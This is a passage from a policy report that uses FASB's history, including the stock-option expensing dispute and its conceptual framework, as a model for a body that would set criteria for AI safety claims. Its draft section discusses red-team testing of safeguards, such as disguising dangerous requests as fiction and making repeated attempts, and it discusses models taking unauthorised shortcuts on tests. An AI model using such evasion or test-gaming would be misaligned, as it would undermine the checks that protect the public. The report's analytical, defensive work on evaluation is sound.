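Recent events show why this difference could matter. In December 2025 the audit board, which had recently survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it, voted to cut its budget by 9% and its members' pay by roughly half, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025). Deloitte's *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget* (2026) reports that the SEC approved the reduced budget of $362.1 million the following month, with an 18.4% cut in the board's support fee. Some observers told CFO Dive they saw an effort to restrain the board's enforcement work. FASB's 2026 budget cut three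 permanent technical posts and added two fellows. Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor, told CFO Dive he regarded this as ordinary cost-cutting and did not expect it to affect standards much.

### Independence and political pressure

Supporters of delegation can point to several protections for FASB's independence. Audit firms and companies cannot withdraw their funding, and FASB does not have to ask Congress for its budget. In its 2003 statement, the SEC said that FASB must use independent judgement and that the SEC does not "dictate the direction or outcome of specific FASB projects". The SEC's authority also helps FASB resist pressure from the companies it writes rules for. The Accounting Principles Board lacked that support in the dispute over the investment credit.

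But the SEC's promise not to dictate outcomes holds only if FASB's conclusions serve investor protection, and the SEC decides whether they do. The SEC can also withdraw recognition or write a rule itself, and FASB's members know this when they deliberate. Open refusals may therefore be rare because the SEC shows restraint, as it partly claims, or because the SEC and FASB usually settle disagreements before the vote. The number of refusals alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

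SEC chairman Paul Atkins recently put public pressure on FASB. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies file one semiannual report instead of three quarterly ones. In the *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, he encouraged FASB to consider amending its standards for interim accounts so that they would not compel companies to disclose immaterial information. FASB was free to decline, and it may have agreed with him. A regulator that notices unnecessary disclosure should be able to say so. But Atkins heads the agency that reviews FASB's fee and can revoke its status, and he made the request as part of a programme to make public listing more attractive.

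The SEC, which has never fully delegated accounting, was reconsidering its own rules at the same time. In February 2026 a senior official invited comments on Regulation S-X, which prescribes the form and content of financial statements, according to Mondaq's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026).

Political preferences may affect which topics FASB takes up more than how it words its standards. Francine McKenna, a journalist and adjunct professor, told CFO Dive that favoured subjects such as crypto would move very quickly while others waited years or never reached the agenda. Her prediction would be hard to prove because a standard-setter can always give a technical reason for delay.

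Companies can still appeal to Congress under this arrangement, as they did when they opposed FASB's plans for employee stock options. A private board whose rules bind thousands of companies should answer to public officials in some way. Delegation protects FASB well against its former donors and fairly well against the annual appropriations process, but much less against a determined SEC chairman or an act of Congress.

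The Foundation's latest appointment also shows the limits of separating the board from the audit profession. The SEC Historical Society's *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards* calls it ironic that standard-setting now systematically excludes public accountants, who had led the work for decades. Yet in August 2026 the Foundation chose FASB's vice chair, Hillary Salo, a former partner at the audit firm KPMG, to chair the board from July 2027 (*Financial Accounting Foundation Names Next Chair of FASB*, 2026). Current audit partners cannot sit on FASB, but the board still draws on people the firms trained. A board for AI safety claims would probably need to draw on former employees of frontier developers in the same way.

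### Clauses for an AI statute

Some of the SEC's influence, including consultation on appointments, rests on its policy statement and does not need a statute. To copy the rest of the arrangement, an AI law would need clauses that:

- give a regulator power to prescribe how developers measure and state safety claims, and to reject system cards that do not comply;
- presume a claim misleading if the developer departed from the recognised criteria, even if it disclosed the departure;
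- allow the regulator to recognise a private body's criteria and to withdraw recognition, preferably after public comment;
- require that most of the body's trustees have had no ties for at least two years to frontier developers or the evaluators they pay (Section 108 mentions only audit firms, and a close copy that mentioned only evaluators would let developers' executives form a majority);
- require the body to consider changes promptly, decide by majority vote and update its criteria as models and tests change;
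- make the body show that it has the technical capacity to improve safety claims and protect the public;
- impose a compulsory fee on developers, capped at the body's budget and outside annual appropriations, which the regulator reviews but does not set;
- base that fee on something other than stock-market value, such as revenue, because some developers have no publicly traded shares;
- require the body to publish an annual report with audited accounts;
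- preserve the regulator's power to write criteria itself or recognise another body; and
- protect developers from liability for following the regulator's rules in good faith.

Thousands of companies pay FASB's fee, so few of them matter much to its budget. An AI body might have fewer than ten payers, and a single developer could supply a fifth of its money or more. Compulsory payment would stop that developer from threatening to leave, but the body would still lose income if the developer failed, merged with a competitor or fell below the size at which the law applied.

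## How FASB makes a standard, shown on employee stock options

The SEC's backing gives a FASB standard its force, but FASB must first write the standard through a published procedure called due process. FASB used this procedure for employee stock options, which let employees buy the company's shares in future at a price the company sets when it grants the options. It took up the subject in 1984 and proposed in 1993 that companies count options as a cost. It dropped the requirement under political pressure, then imposed it in 2004. The SEC Historical Society's *“Worthless” Stock Options* describes the dispute as perhaps the most controversial and stressful period in accounting standard-setting.

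### The board and its procedure

Under FASB's *Rules of Procedure* (2011), the board's seven full-time members should collectively have knowledge of investing, accounting, finance, business, education and research, and the Financial Accounting Foundation's trustees restrict the members' personal investments. A standard needs a majority of the full board, normally four votes. The trustees unanimously dropped an earlier supermajority requirement, according to *FASB moves to simple majority vote*.

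Brandon Browne, an accountant on a fellowship at FASB, outlined the current procedure in PwC's *Setting the standard* (2026), a podcast. Together with the written rules, his account gives eight steps:

1. A company, auditor, investor, regulator or anyone else asks FASB to deal with a problem. Every few years FASB also asks the public what it should work on.
2. FASB's staff research the problem, and the board votes on whether to add a project to its technical agenda, the list of standards it is actively working on. It considers whether the problem is widespread, whether the project has a clear scope and whether a solution exists.
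3. The board debates the issues in public meetings and reaches tentative decisions.
4. A majority approves an exposure draft, a proposed standard that FASB publishes for comment. Any member who voted against it explains why in the same document.
5. The public sends comment letters. FASB generally allows at least 60 days for a major change and at least 25 for a narrower one. It may also hold hearings and try out the proposal with companies.
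6. The board debates the proposal again in the light of the comments.
7. Members vote on the final standard by written ballot. FASB publishes each member's vote, the dissenters' reasons and a "basis for conclusions", which explains why the board accepted some alternatives and rejected others.
8. Once the standard is out, FASB conducts a post-implementation review to check whether the information is worth what it costs to produce.

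The board does not have to follow the majority of the letters. Under its rules, members decide based on their own judgement of how useful the resulting information would be.

Many requests stop at the second step. FASB's chair alone decided which projects to take up until 2013, when the trustees gave that decision to a majority of the board, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *New agenda process seeks transparency for FASB, GASB* (2013). The latest public consultation, opened in January 2025, drew more than 100 responses. The board has since added two projects on crypto-assets and several on other subjects. It declined to take up partnership accounting, personal financial statements and payments that airlines receive from vendors, generally because it thought the problem was too rare, the existing rules were sufficient or no solution was feasible.

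These choices fit Francine McKenna's prediction that politically favoured subjects such as crypto would move quickly, but politics may not be the reason. In December 2021, many respondents to a consultation already wanted FASB to prioritise digital assets, among other subjects, according to Crowe's *Our outlook on the FASB research and technical agendas*.

### How the old rule produced an expense of zero

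In 1972 the Accounting Principles Board told companies to measure an employee stock option by its intrinsic value, the amount by which the share's market price exceeds the price the employee would pay for the share. Most companies set the two prices equal on the day they granted the option, so its intrinsic value that day was zero and they recorded no expense.

Yet an at-the-money option is worth something. An employee who can buy a share for $40 at any time in the next few years gains $20 if the price rises to $60, and can choose not to buy if it falls to $30. Investors pay for rights like this. The alternative to intrinsic value is fair value, an estimate of what the option is worth on the day the company grants it. An option-pricing model produces the estimate from the share price, the price the employee would pay, the option's expected life, how much the share price is expected to fluctuate,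 the share's dividends and the interest rate on a safe investment. Such models came into wide use only after 1972.

Suppose a company grants one million at-the-money options and a model values them at $8 each. Employees must stay for four years before they can use them, a period known as vesting. The options are worth $8 million in total, and the company spreads that cost over the four years:

1,000,000 options × $8 ÷ 4 years = $2 million a year

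If the company earns $10 million a year before the cost of options, its profit depends on the rule in force. The figures ignore tax.

| Rule | Method | Yearly expense | Reported profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 opinion | Intrinsic value | $0 | $10 million |
| 1995 standard | Intrinsic value, if the company keeps it | $0 | $10 million, with a note giving $8 million as the fair-value result |
| 1995 standard | Fair value, if the company adopts it | $2 million | $8 million |
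| 2004 standard | Fair value | $2 million | $8 million |

Under the 2004 standard, the company must also estimate how many employees will leave before their options vest. If it expects to cancel a tenth of the options, the yearly expense falls to $1.8 million. The company does not revise the $8 if the share price later drops.

The 1972 rule also treated similar payments differently. A company usually recorded an expense for options that vested only if employees met a performance target, but none for ordinary options, even if they were worth more. Dennis Beresford (1994), then FASB's chairman, pointed out in a letter to Senator John Kerry that a company recorded an expense when it gave options to a celebrity for an endorsement, but not when it gave the same options to its staff.

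### Nine years before a proposal

The large audit firms, the AICPA and the SEC had all asked FASB to reconsider the 1972 rule, and in March 1984 the board added the project to its agenda. FASB's *Accounting for Stock-Based Compensation* (1995) recounts what followed. Each time the question came up, members voted unanimously that options were a cost that belonged in the accounts, but they found it harder to decide when and how to measure that cost. The board received more than 200 letters between 1985 and 1988, most of them objecting to tentative decisions, although people normally wait for an exposure draft before writing.

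Late in 1988 the board stopped work on options to examine its definitions of a liability and of equity, the owners' stake in the company. Companies reported different costs depending on whether they settled a plan in cash or in shares, and the board could not make the two consistent without changing those definitions. It asked the public about them in 1990. More than 90% of respondents said that a company's promise to issue its own shares is equity, because the company does not have to hand over any assets. In February 1992, more than three years after stopping work on options, the board left the definitions unchanged and returned to the project.

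The board then discussed options at 19 public meetings in 1992 and 1993. Pay consultants told the board that, because of the accounting, companies offered far fewer performance plans than ordinary ones. This weakened the idea that the existing rule was neutral, since the rule already influenced how companies paid people.

### The 1993 exposure draft and the Senate

On June 30, 1993, FASB (1993) proposed that companies record the fair value of all options they granted after 1996 as an expense over the vesting period. Companies would first disclose the effect in a note, so that they and their investors could get used to the figures. FASB allowed six months for comments, and more than 25 companies took part in a field test.

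The board received 1,786 letters, about 1,000 of them form letters. In March 1994 it held six days of hearings in Connecticut and California, where 73 organisations spoke. A memo for a Silicon Valley employee rally that month warned that "7 Bureaucrats" threatened the region's security. Those pressing FASB, Congress and the SEC to drop the proposal included groups of corporate executives and institutional investors, the six largest audit firms and the Treasury secretary, according to Rubinstein (1994), who attended FASB's roundtable on the subject in April.

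The opponents' strongest argument was that the cost was hard to measure. Employees cannot sell their options, and they lose them if they leave too soon, so a model that works for options traded between investors may overvalue them. Beresford acknowledged that the draft's adjustments for this might be inadequate. But an uncertain value does not make zero a good estimate. If reasonable models had valued the options in the example at $6 to $10, the yearly cost would have been between $1.5 million and $2.5 million.

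Opponents also argued that the company spends no cash and that existing shareholders bear the cost, because new shares dilute their stake. FASB replied that a company records a cost when it pays a supplier in shares, and it saw no reason to treat employees differently.

The argument that most influenced Congress was economic. Young technology companies paid staff in options because they were short of cash, and their executives feared that lower reported profits would drive investors away. This fear makes sense only if investors judge companies by reported profit without adjusting for options, in which case the old rule was misleading them. Beresford told Kerry that FASB could avoid the effect only by colouring the information to benefit companies that used options at the expense of those that did not.

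On May 3, 1994, the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a non-binding resolution that FASB should not change the accounting for options "at this time". It also passed a resolution that Congress should not damage FASB's objectivity by legislating accounting rules. The two resolutions are hard to reconcile, though neither wrote an accounting rule into law. CFO magazine reports that Senator Joseph Lieberman and others threatened to cut FASB's funding, which still depended on voluntary contributions.

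Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, had publicly defended FASB's independence, but he then advised the board not to risk its future by requiring companies to record employee stock options as an expense. Levitt later called this "the biggest mistake I made" in eight years at the SEC, according to CFO.

### The retreat to a footnote

In December 1994 the board decided to encourage, but not require, companies to record the expense. A company could keep the 1972 method if it disclosed in a note what its profit would have been under fair value. FASB issued the standard in October 1995 by five votes to two.

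In its basis for conclusions, the board wrote that it still considered options a cost and that disclosure did not adequately substitute for including that cost in profit. It had chosen disclosure to end a debate that "threatened the future of accounting standards setting in the private sector". It also avoided endorsing opponents' arguments it thought wrong, such as the claim that an at-the-money option has no value, because companies could have used them against later standards.

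The dissenters, John Foster and James Leisenring, agreed with the majority about the accounting but objected that controversy and a threat to FASB were not proper reasons to leave out a cost that met the board's own tests. They were right about the board's principles, but the majority may have been right about the danger to FASB. The SEC had withdrawn its support on this issue, and the Accounting Principles Board's experience in 1963 had shown that it was dangerous for a private board to go ahead without that support.

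Nearly all companies kept the old method, so two companies' headline profits could still differ solely because one had adopted fair value. But FASB's retreat achieved more than the Accounting Principles Board's surrender over the investment credit, because companies that kept the old method now had to publish the fair-value figure as well, calculated under a common rule. Analysts could use the notes to compare companies on the same basis, but only once a year, because FASB did not require the figure in quarterly reports. If AI developers resisted a common score, a body writing criteria for safety claims could similarly let each developer lead with its own result but require it to publish the common one beside it.

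### The requirement to expense

Enron and the other accounting scandals changed the politics. Companies began to adopt fair value voluntarily to make their accounts more credible. By July 2004 the investment bank Bear Stearns had counted 753 that had done so or planned to, including 120 of the S&P 500. The IASB required companies to expense stock options in February 2004. FASB issued a new exposure draft on March 31, according to *Financial Accounting Standards*. The public had until June 30 to comment, the trade publication PLANSPONSOR reported.

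Opponents again turned to Congress. *Stock Options* (Lyke and Shorter, 2005), a paper for members of Congress, describes a bill that the House of Representatives passed on July 20, 2004. It would have limited the expense to options for highly paid executives, exempted small businesses and delayed the change until officials had completed a study. This time the SEC supported FASB throughout, and the bill did not become law. FASB issued the requirement on December 16. The SEC later postponed its start by six months for many companies.

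FASB's *Share-Based Payment* (2004) was close to the 1993 proposal. It again based the cost on fair value at the grant date and spread it over the employee's period of service. The board did this partly to improve comparability. The SEC's support, the scandals and the international standard explain the board's success in 2004 better than new accounting theory does, because members had accepted the main argument for an expense since the 1980s. Nine years of published notes may also have helped, because companies had been calculating the number they had once called impossible to estimate.

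The evidence on economic harm was mixed. The Congressional Budget Office found little sign in 2004 that expensing options would damage the economy. The consulting firm Towers Perrin compared 335 companies that chose to expense options in 2003 with about 900 in two large share indexes and found that the two groups' shares performed about the same. But those 335 had volunteered, and companies with very large option costs had the most reason not to volunteer. Bear Stearns estimated that expensing would have cut the 2003 profits of companies in the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 index by 44%.

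The predictions about pay proved more accurate. In a 2005 Deloitte survey, 75% of senior executives said their companies were reducing the number of options they granted or had already done so, with ordinary employees affected most. Another survey found that the value of options fell by almost 60% between 2001 and 2004, though the accounting change can't explain the whole drop because most of that period came before FASB's new proposal. FASB held that such effects should carry no weight. But better measurement can still change what companies do, and the people who lose as a result won't see it as just a technical change.

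The project took almost 21 years from the first agenda decision to the final requirement. The formal steps went much faster once political conditions allowed. FASB needed 28 months to get from the first exposure draft to the weaker 1995 standard, and less than nine months to get from the second draft to the stronger one.

Technical difficulty can also keep a subject unresolved. Browne estimates that hedge accounting, which covers contracts companies use to protect themselves against changes in prices or interest rates, has been on FASB's agenda in some form for roughly 20 years. CFO Dive reported a unanimous vote on one set of changes that was narrower than FASB had originally planned. The board has now divided the subject into short-, medium- and long-term projects so it can fix particular problems while its staff reconsider the whole approach.

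### Who shapes the standards

The stock option dispute alone cannot show how influence on FASB usually works. *How does the FASB make decisions?* (Jiang, Wang and Wangerin, 2018) examines 211 standards issued between 1973 and 2014, recording why the board took up each project, who raised the issue and why members dissented. FASB's most common reason for starting a project was to reduce inconsistent practice or guidance, and more than half of the standards aimed to improve comparability. FASB most often named the SEC, the AICPA and the large audit firms as having raised the issue.

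Investors, whom the standards are meant to serve, are not among those three. Auditors may therefore have considerable influence over which problems FASB considers, but this does not prove that they control its decisions. The large audit firms helped start the stock option project and lobbied against its result a decade later. Auditors also see more companies' accounts than almost anyone else, so they would probably notice inconsistencies first. Because Jiang and colleagues relied on the parties FASB named, their counts cannot capture private conversations that led to a project or prevented one.

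The same researchers found some evidence that dissenting members' reasons reflected their professional backgrounds. But background did not fully explain members' views on fair value, which varied with the subject. The link to background fits the stock option vote only loosely, because all seven members agreed that options were a cost and divided over whether to give way.

Auditors and companies may also influence FASB through its staff. Some staff are fellows, who typically come from an audit firm, a company or a university for about two years and expect to return to the employer that sponsored them. Browne was a director at PwC before his fellowship. Fellows bring FASB knowledge of how companies apply its rules, but they have a reason not to antagonise a future employer. They do not vote, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

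*Political Lobbying on Accounting Standards* (Zeff, 2025) collects 35 cases of political lobbying of standard-setters since the 1940s. Zeff uses the term for outsiders' efforts to stop a proposed standard, usually made by companies, trade associations or governments, and usually with an open or implied threat. The lobbyists typically warned of economic harm. Zeff chose these cases because political lobbying occurred, so they are better evidence of its methods than of how often it succeeds. They do show that the stock option dispute was not an isolated case.

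### The case for lobbying in the open

People who must follow a rule will try to influence it, and they often know things that the people writing it do not. FASB defends its procedure by arguing that this debate should be public. In 1995 the board wrote that it encouraged argument over its exposure drafts, that final standards generally improved as a result, and that the two sides usually moved closer together. It keeps comment letters on a public file, and anyone can read how it answered the main objections. If a company claims in a letter that a standard is unworkable, investors and rival companies can challenge the claim, which they cannot do when the company makes it in a private meeting.

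The stock option project supports part of this defence. Readers in 1995 could see who had opposed the draft, which objections the board accepted, and that the board had given way for political reasons. The dissents recorded the case for a requirement nine years before the board adopted one. But the two sides did not move closer together. FASB wrote that the controversy grew throughout the process, unlike controversies over other subjects. An open procedure also favours groups that can organise a thousand form letters or send witnesses to a hearing, which investors with small stakes in many companies rarely do.

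Some of the pressure on FASB came from outside its formal procedure. Senators could threaten its funding without writing a comment letter, and Levitt's advice to retreat probably mattered more than any of the 1,786 letters the board received. FASB can require its own members to deliberate in public, but not the SEC or Congress.

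## The conceptual framework and what one for AI safety claims would contain

Two FASB members dissented over stock options in 1995, arguing that options met the board's own tests for a cost. Those tests come from FASB's conceptual framework, which states what financial reports are for, what makes information useful and what terms such as "asset" mean. The framework does not bind companies. It guides the board when it writes standards but does not itself change GAAP (Bramwell, 2024, *FASB Wraps Up Work on Its Conceptual Framework By Issuing Final Chapter*).

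### Why the boards wrote frameworks

The Wheat group, which designed FASB, did not expect the board to write a conceptual framework and preferred to leave basic research to academics. FASB decided within months to write one. *Evolution of the conceptual framework for business enterprises in the United States* (Zeff, 1999) quotes Robert Sprouse, one of the first board members, explaining that the board did so because it was trying to write rules on research and development costs without an agreed concept of an asset, and on uncertain losses without an agreed concept of a liability.

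FASB could build on a 1973 report on the objectives of financial statements by the Trueblood Committee, an AICPA group. The report started from the basic objective of providing information useful for economic decisions. When FASB asked about this objective, only 37% of respondents recommended adopting it, and 22% wanted to reject it outright. Opponents thought accounts existed mainly to report how managers had looked after the company's assets. Marshall Armstrong, FASB's chairman, saw that if readers' needs came second, managers could claim to be the best judges of which accounting methods to use.

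The project produced 30 publications and more than 3,000 pages between 1974 and 1985, but FASB did not issue the final chapter until July 2024. Bloomberg Law attributes the delay partly to the Enron scandal, the financial crisis and the failed effort to merge American and international standards.

The IASB's predecessor published its own framework in 1989, and Zeff counts it among several that imitated FASB's. The IASB and FASB later wrote a joint chapter on useful information before abandoning the rest of their joint project, and their texts remain close. *Qualitative characteristics of useful financial information*, the Australian standard-setter's version of the international chapter, warns in almost the same words as FASB's version that forward-looking information may need different treatment.

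### Whom the reports serve and what makes them useful

The only primary users of financial reports that FASB recognizes are present and potential investors, lenders and other creditors who are deciding whether to provide a company with money. David Solomons, the accounting professor who drafted an early part of the framework, gave FASB's statement of purpose a C, partly because it ignored employees and tax authorities. The Trueblood Committee had earlier wanted companies to also report activities, such as pollution, that impose sacrifices on people who do not benefit from them.

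The choice of user matters because FASB defines usefulness by that user's decisions. *Chapter 3, Qualitative Characteristics of Useful Financial Information* (FASB, 2018) names two essential qualities, relevance and faithful representation. Information is relevant if it could make a difference to a decision, by helping the user make a prediction or check an earlier one. It is a faithful representation if it is complete, neutral and free from error. An estimate can be a faithful representation without being exact, provided the company labels it as an estimate, explains its limits and applies a suitable method correctly.

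FASB used to call faithful representation "reliability". It dropped the word because some people took it to mean precision and others thought it meant that an outsider could check the figure. It also excluded prudence, a deliberate lean towards pessimistic figures, from faithful representation, because a company that understates its assets this year will often overstate its profits later.

Four further qualities make relevant, faithful information more useful:

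- Comparability lets users see similarities and differences between items. FASB distinguishes it from uniformity, because "like things must look alike and different things must look different".
- Verifiability means that knowledgeable, independent observers could broadly agree that a figure is faithful. A range with probabilities can pass this test as well as a single number.
- Timeliness means that the information arrives before the user has to decide.
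- Understandability comes from clear, concise presentation. FASB assumes a diligent reader with a reasonable knowledge of business, and does not excuse a company from reporting something because it is complicated.

None of these four qualities can make irrelevant or misleading information useful. The 1989 international framework ranked comparability equal to relevance, but the joint chapter ranked it lower. Cost limits all the qualities, since the benefits of a requirement should justify what companies and readers spend on it.

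In practice, the board first identifies something users need to know about, then chooses the most relevant information on it and asks whether companies can represent that information faithfully. If they cannot, the board tries the next most relevant kind. According to a staff paper for the IASB, a process like this was appealing because earlier attempts to rank the qualities, or trade one against another, had done little to help board members decide.

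### Definitions, recognition and measurement

*Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting, Chapter 4, Elements of Financial Statements* (FASB, 2021) defines ten elements, the broad classes from which companies build their accounts. The definitions of assets and liabilities underpin the other eight, including revenue and expenses. An asset is "a present right of an entity to an economic benefit". A shop may profit from the public road outside, but the road is not its asset because the shop cannot keep others off it. A licence to operate lorries on the state's highways, however, can be an asset.

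The definition helps to settle how to record the cost of arranging a loan. Suppose a company borrows $10 million and pays its lawyers and underwriters $200,000 to arrange the loan. Although the loan will benefit the business for years, the payment gives the company no continuing right to anything from the lawyers or underwriters. In *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting, Chapter 6, Measurement* (2024), FASB concludes that such costs are expenses, not assets. Under the method based on original cost, the company deducts them from the recorded debt, which starts at $9.8 million and rises to $10 million by the repayment date. This case was easier than stock options because it put few companies' profits at risk.

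FASB has also had to fix its definition of a liability. The older version, quoted in Gill's *Liabilities*, began with "probable future sacrifices of economic benefits". In its *Tentative Board Decisions* of June 2021, the board removed "probable" and "future". *FASB Reaffirms Proposed Concepts for Definition of a Liability* (Lugo, 2021) gives the wording the board had proposed as "a present obligation of an entity to transfer an economic benefit". The older wording made it easy to confuse whether an obligation exists with how likely the company is to pay. For example, a company that guarantees another firm's loan has an obligation even if it never expects to pay.

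FASB deliberately separates these definitions from recognition and measurement. To enter the financial statements, an item must meet a definition and pass further tests, including a cost test. The US federal government's accounting board takes a similar approach in *Concepts 5* (FASAB, 2007). If an item meets a definition but nobody can reasonably estimate its amount, the government may still describe it in the notes.

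FASB recognises two measurement systems. An entry price is what the company paid, and an exit price is what it would receive in a sale. Suppose a company buys gold for $1 million and its market value rises to $1.3 million. Under the entry price system, the company keeps the gold on its books at $1 million until it sells. Under the exit price system, it records the gold at $1.3 million and reports the $300,000 gain immediately. FASB favours exit prices where any owner would get the same price, as with gold, and entry prices where the result depends on the particular business, as with a retailer's stock.

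The chapter does not specify which system to use for any particular asset, but it improves on FASB's 1984 attempt, which Solomons graded an F. That attempt listed five measurement bases already in use and offered little help in choosing among them.

### How much a framework can decide

Sceptics doubt that documents like these settle much. Nicholas Dopuch and Shyam Sunder, two accounting academics, argued in 1980 that people involved in financial reporting have conflicting interests. An auditor, for example, may oppose useful information if it increases the risk of lawsuits but not the fee. As Zeff summarises their argument, a statement of objectives cannot remove such conflicts, so standards will always be compromises.

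Other critics objected that the concepts were too broad. Solomons applied the definition of a liability to pensions and found it inadequate. In a 1982 study, Sunder and two colleagues tested 11 of the framework's qualities with 26 former members of FASB and its predecessor. The former members disagreed about what the qualities meant for particular accounting questions, and nine of the 11 failed the researchers' test of whether policymakers could apply them. Pelham Gore later examined three standards and concluded that the framework had made little difference to any of them.

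If the board's decisions depend so little on the concepts, the main use of the concepts may be to make those decisions look principled. Zeff could not tell from published documents whether the framework changed members' minds or gave them something to cite for views they already held.

Defenders of the framework reply that a shared vocabulary narrows later disputes. Arthur Wyatt, who joined FASB shortly after it issued the 1984 statement, reported that members and staff referred to the framework constantly, and that outsiders used it to challenge the board's tentative decisions. Much of this testimony comes from people who worked for FASB. The stock option project gives the defenders some independent support, because the members' early agreement that options were a cost narrowed the board's debate, though it did not restrain the Senate.

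The two sides are partly answering different questions. A framework cannot reconcile people who want different outcomes, but it can rule out some answers if its definitions are precise enough. The accounting theorist Robert Sterling proposed a demanding test in 1982: others should be able to retrace the logical steps from the concepts to a specific rule. Otherwise, he warned, a board might use its concepts to rationalise positions it had already taken.

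### A draft framework for AI safety claims

The draft below is this report's own, and no standard-setter has adopted it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) makes a narrower proposal for a related problem, with seven principles for counting the money and computing power that go into a model. The count matters because some laws apply only above a threshold. The principles would allow reasonable estimates but require an itemised report that justifies each estimate and exemption. The paper points out that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported direct costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model but left out the cost of training R1, a stronger model it used to improve V3. A safety claim can mislead in the same way if the developer chooses what to leave out.

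**The user.** The draft defines the primary user of safety claims as an outsider who is exposed to a model's risks and cannot inspect the developer's records. This follows the Trueblood Committee's view that accounts should mainly serve people with limited means of getting information elsewhere. A regulator may be able to demand more information, as California does when it collects confidential summaries of risks from internal use, and a large customer can test a model on its own work. Members of the public can do neither, although a model may harm them. In practice, researchers, journalists and legislators will often read the claims on the public's behalf.

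Choosing the regulator instead would also be reasonable, because regulators can act on what they read and can receive details that would help attackers if a developer published them. The draft would send those details to the regulator in confidence but keep the result and the main test conditions public.

The framework would specify what each kind of claim is about. Developers would report dangerous capabilities for the model without its safeguards, because someone may steal the model or bypass the safeguards. They would report how well safeguards work for the deployed system, meaning a named version of the model, its filters and the route through which people use it. Claims about the whole company would cover matters such as internal use and the security of stored models.

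Developers often release several versions of nearly the same model, and testing each one fully may be wasteful. For this reason, Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers may want to regulate developers or families of models. The draft would let one claim cover several versions if the developer tests enough to show that the differences do not materially change the result.

A model has a capability if it can complete a defined task with stated tools and effort, and can do so again when the developer repeats the test, which helps exclude lucky guesses. How often the model succeeds is a separate question of measurement, just as FASB now separates whether an obligation exists from how likely payment is. For example, a model that writes a working cyberattack in 2% of attempts has that capability.

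A failed test is harder to interpret, because the developer may not have tried hard enough at elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance through better prompts, tools or extra training. The draft would therefore have developers write "not shown at this level of effort" rather than "absent". If a developer sees a capability but cannot estimate its frequency, the developer must describe it in words, as FASAB allows for items without a reliable figure.

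Success also needs a definition, as METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. For claims about danger, the draft would count an unauthorised shortcut as a success if an attacker could use it outside the test, but not if it exploits a bug found only in the test environment.

**The measurement basis.** Suppose a developer gives a model 200 tasks taken from real cyberattacks. These invented results show three figures it could publish.

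| Basis | How the developer gets the figure | Result | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | Runs the tasks with ordinary prompts and tools | 40 of 200, or 20% | Judging everyday performance |
| Best score under strong elicitation | Improves the prompts, adds tools and trains the model for the tasks | 90 of 200, or 45% | Judging what a skilled attacker could achieve |
| Upper bound | Adds a 95% allowance for sampling error to the best score | About 51% | Comparing the model with a danger threshold |

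Under the draft, the choice among these depends on the decision the reader has to make, much as FASB's choice between prices depends on how a company uses an asset. A developer whose threshold is 50% could not claim, based on the 45% score, that its model is safely below it. The upper bound here accounts only for the limited number of tasks, so the developer would have to discuss separately the better elicitation methods that someone may discover after release.

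An upper bound is deliberately pessimistic, which seems to conflict with FASB's objection to prudence. That objection partly applies to AI too, since a developer that exaggerates the danger of this year's model can make next year's look safer than it is. Publishing the bound beside the best estimate solves most of this problem, because readers can see how much caution the developer has added.

### Testing the draft on a 99% claim

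Suppose a developer claims that its "safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests". Its staff sent 1,000 dangerous requests, once each, and the safeguards blocked 990.

The claim depends first on which requests the staff chose. Suppose 900 were plainly worded and 100 were disguised, for instance as fiction, and the safeguards blocked all 900 plain requests but only 90 of the disguised ones. Had the staff used 500 of each, the same safeguards would have blocked about 95% overall. The developer could therefore raise its headline figure by adding more plainly worded requests, without improving its safeguards.

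The number of requests affects how much confidence the result deserves. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably consistent with a test. For 990 blocked out of 1,000, it runs from 98.2% to 99.5%. For 99 out of 100, the blocked rate is the same, but the interval runs from 94.6% to almost 100%, so as many as one request in 18 might get through. Both calculations assume the requests are independent. If the staff took 50 ideas and reworded each one 20 times, the test provides much less information than 1,000 separate requests would. The interval also doesn't cover kinds of attack that the staff never tried.

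Attackers can also try more than once. If every attempt has the same chance of success and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (share blocked)^(number of attempts)

| Attempts by one attacker | Safeguards block 99% each time | Safeguards block 90% each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | More than 99.9% |

Real attempts are seldom independent. At one extreme, the same ten requests always get through and the other 990 never do, so repeating a blocked request achieves nothing. An attacker who learns from each refusal could succeed more often than the table suggests, while a developer that suspends accounts after a few blocked requests could prevent most later attempts. The 99% figure is consistent with all these cases, so the developer has to test repeated attacks directly.

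Suppose it hires 40 skilled testers and gives each of them 100 attempts. Fourteen obtain an answer that an expert judges would be of real help in causing harm. The developer must also disclose how often its safeguards block harmless requests, because a system could stop every dangerous request by refusing everything. Under the draft, it would publish something like this:

> With safeguards on, version 4.2 blocked 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests, including 90 of 100 disguised ones. When 40 skilled testers made up to 100 attempts each, 14 (35%; 95% confidence interval 21% to 52%) obtained a harmful answer. The safeguards also blocked 3% of harmless requests.

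The 35% result is the relevant one for someone worried about a determined attacker, and it is hard to infer from the 99% figure. The draft passes part of Sterling's test, because two people applying it should agree that the developer cannot publish the 99% figure alone. But they could still choose testers of different skill or allow different numbers of attempts, and then their results would not be comparable. A detailed standard would have to specify those conditions.

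A body writing AI criteria would also have to decide who holds the test requests. If every developer uses the same published set, their results will be comparable at first, but developers can then tune their safeguards to those requests. An independent body could keep the set secret and replace part of it each year, but outsiders could then not check the requests, and results from different years would be harder to compare. FASB accepts a temporary loss of comparability when a new standard makes information more relevant, and a body writing AI criteria would often have to do the same.

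## How interpretation bodies settle unclear cases

Companies will meet cases that even a detailed standard does not clearly cover. IAS 38, the international standard on intangible assets, covers things of value without physical form, such as software. The IASB's predecessor wrote it before companies commonly rented software over the internet. Under IAS 38, something is a company's asset only if the company controls it. When a customer pays to adapt a program that runs on a supplier's computers, accountants can reasonably disagree about who controls the program.

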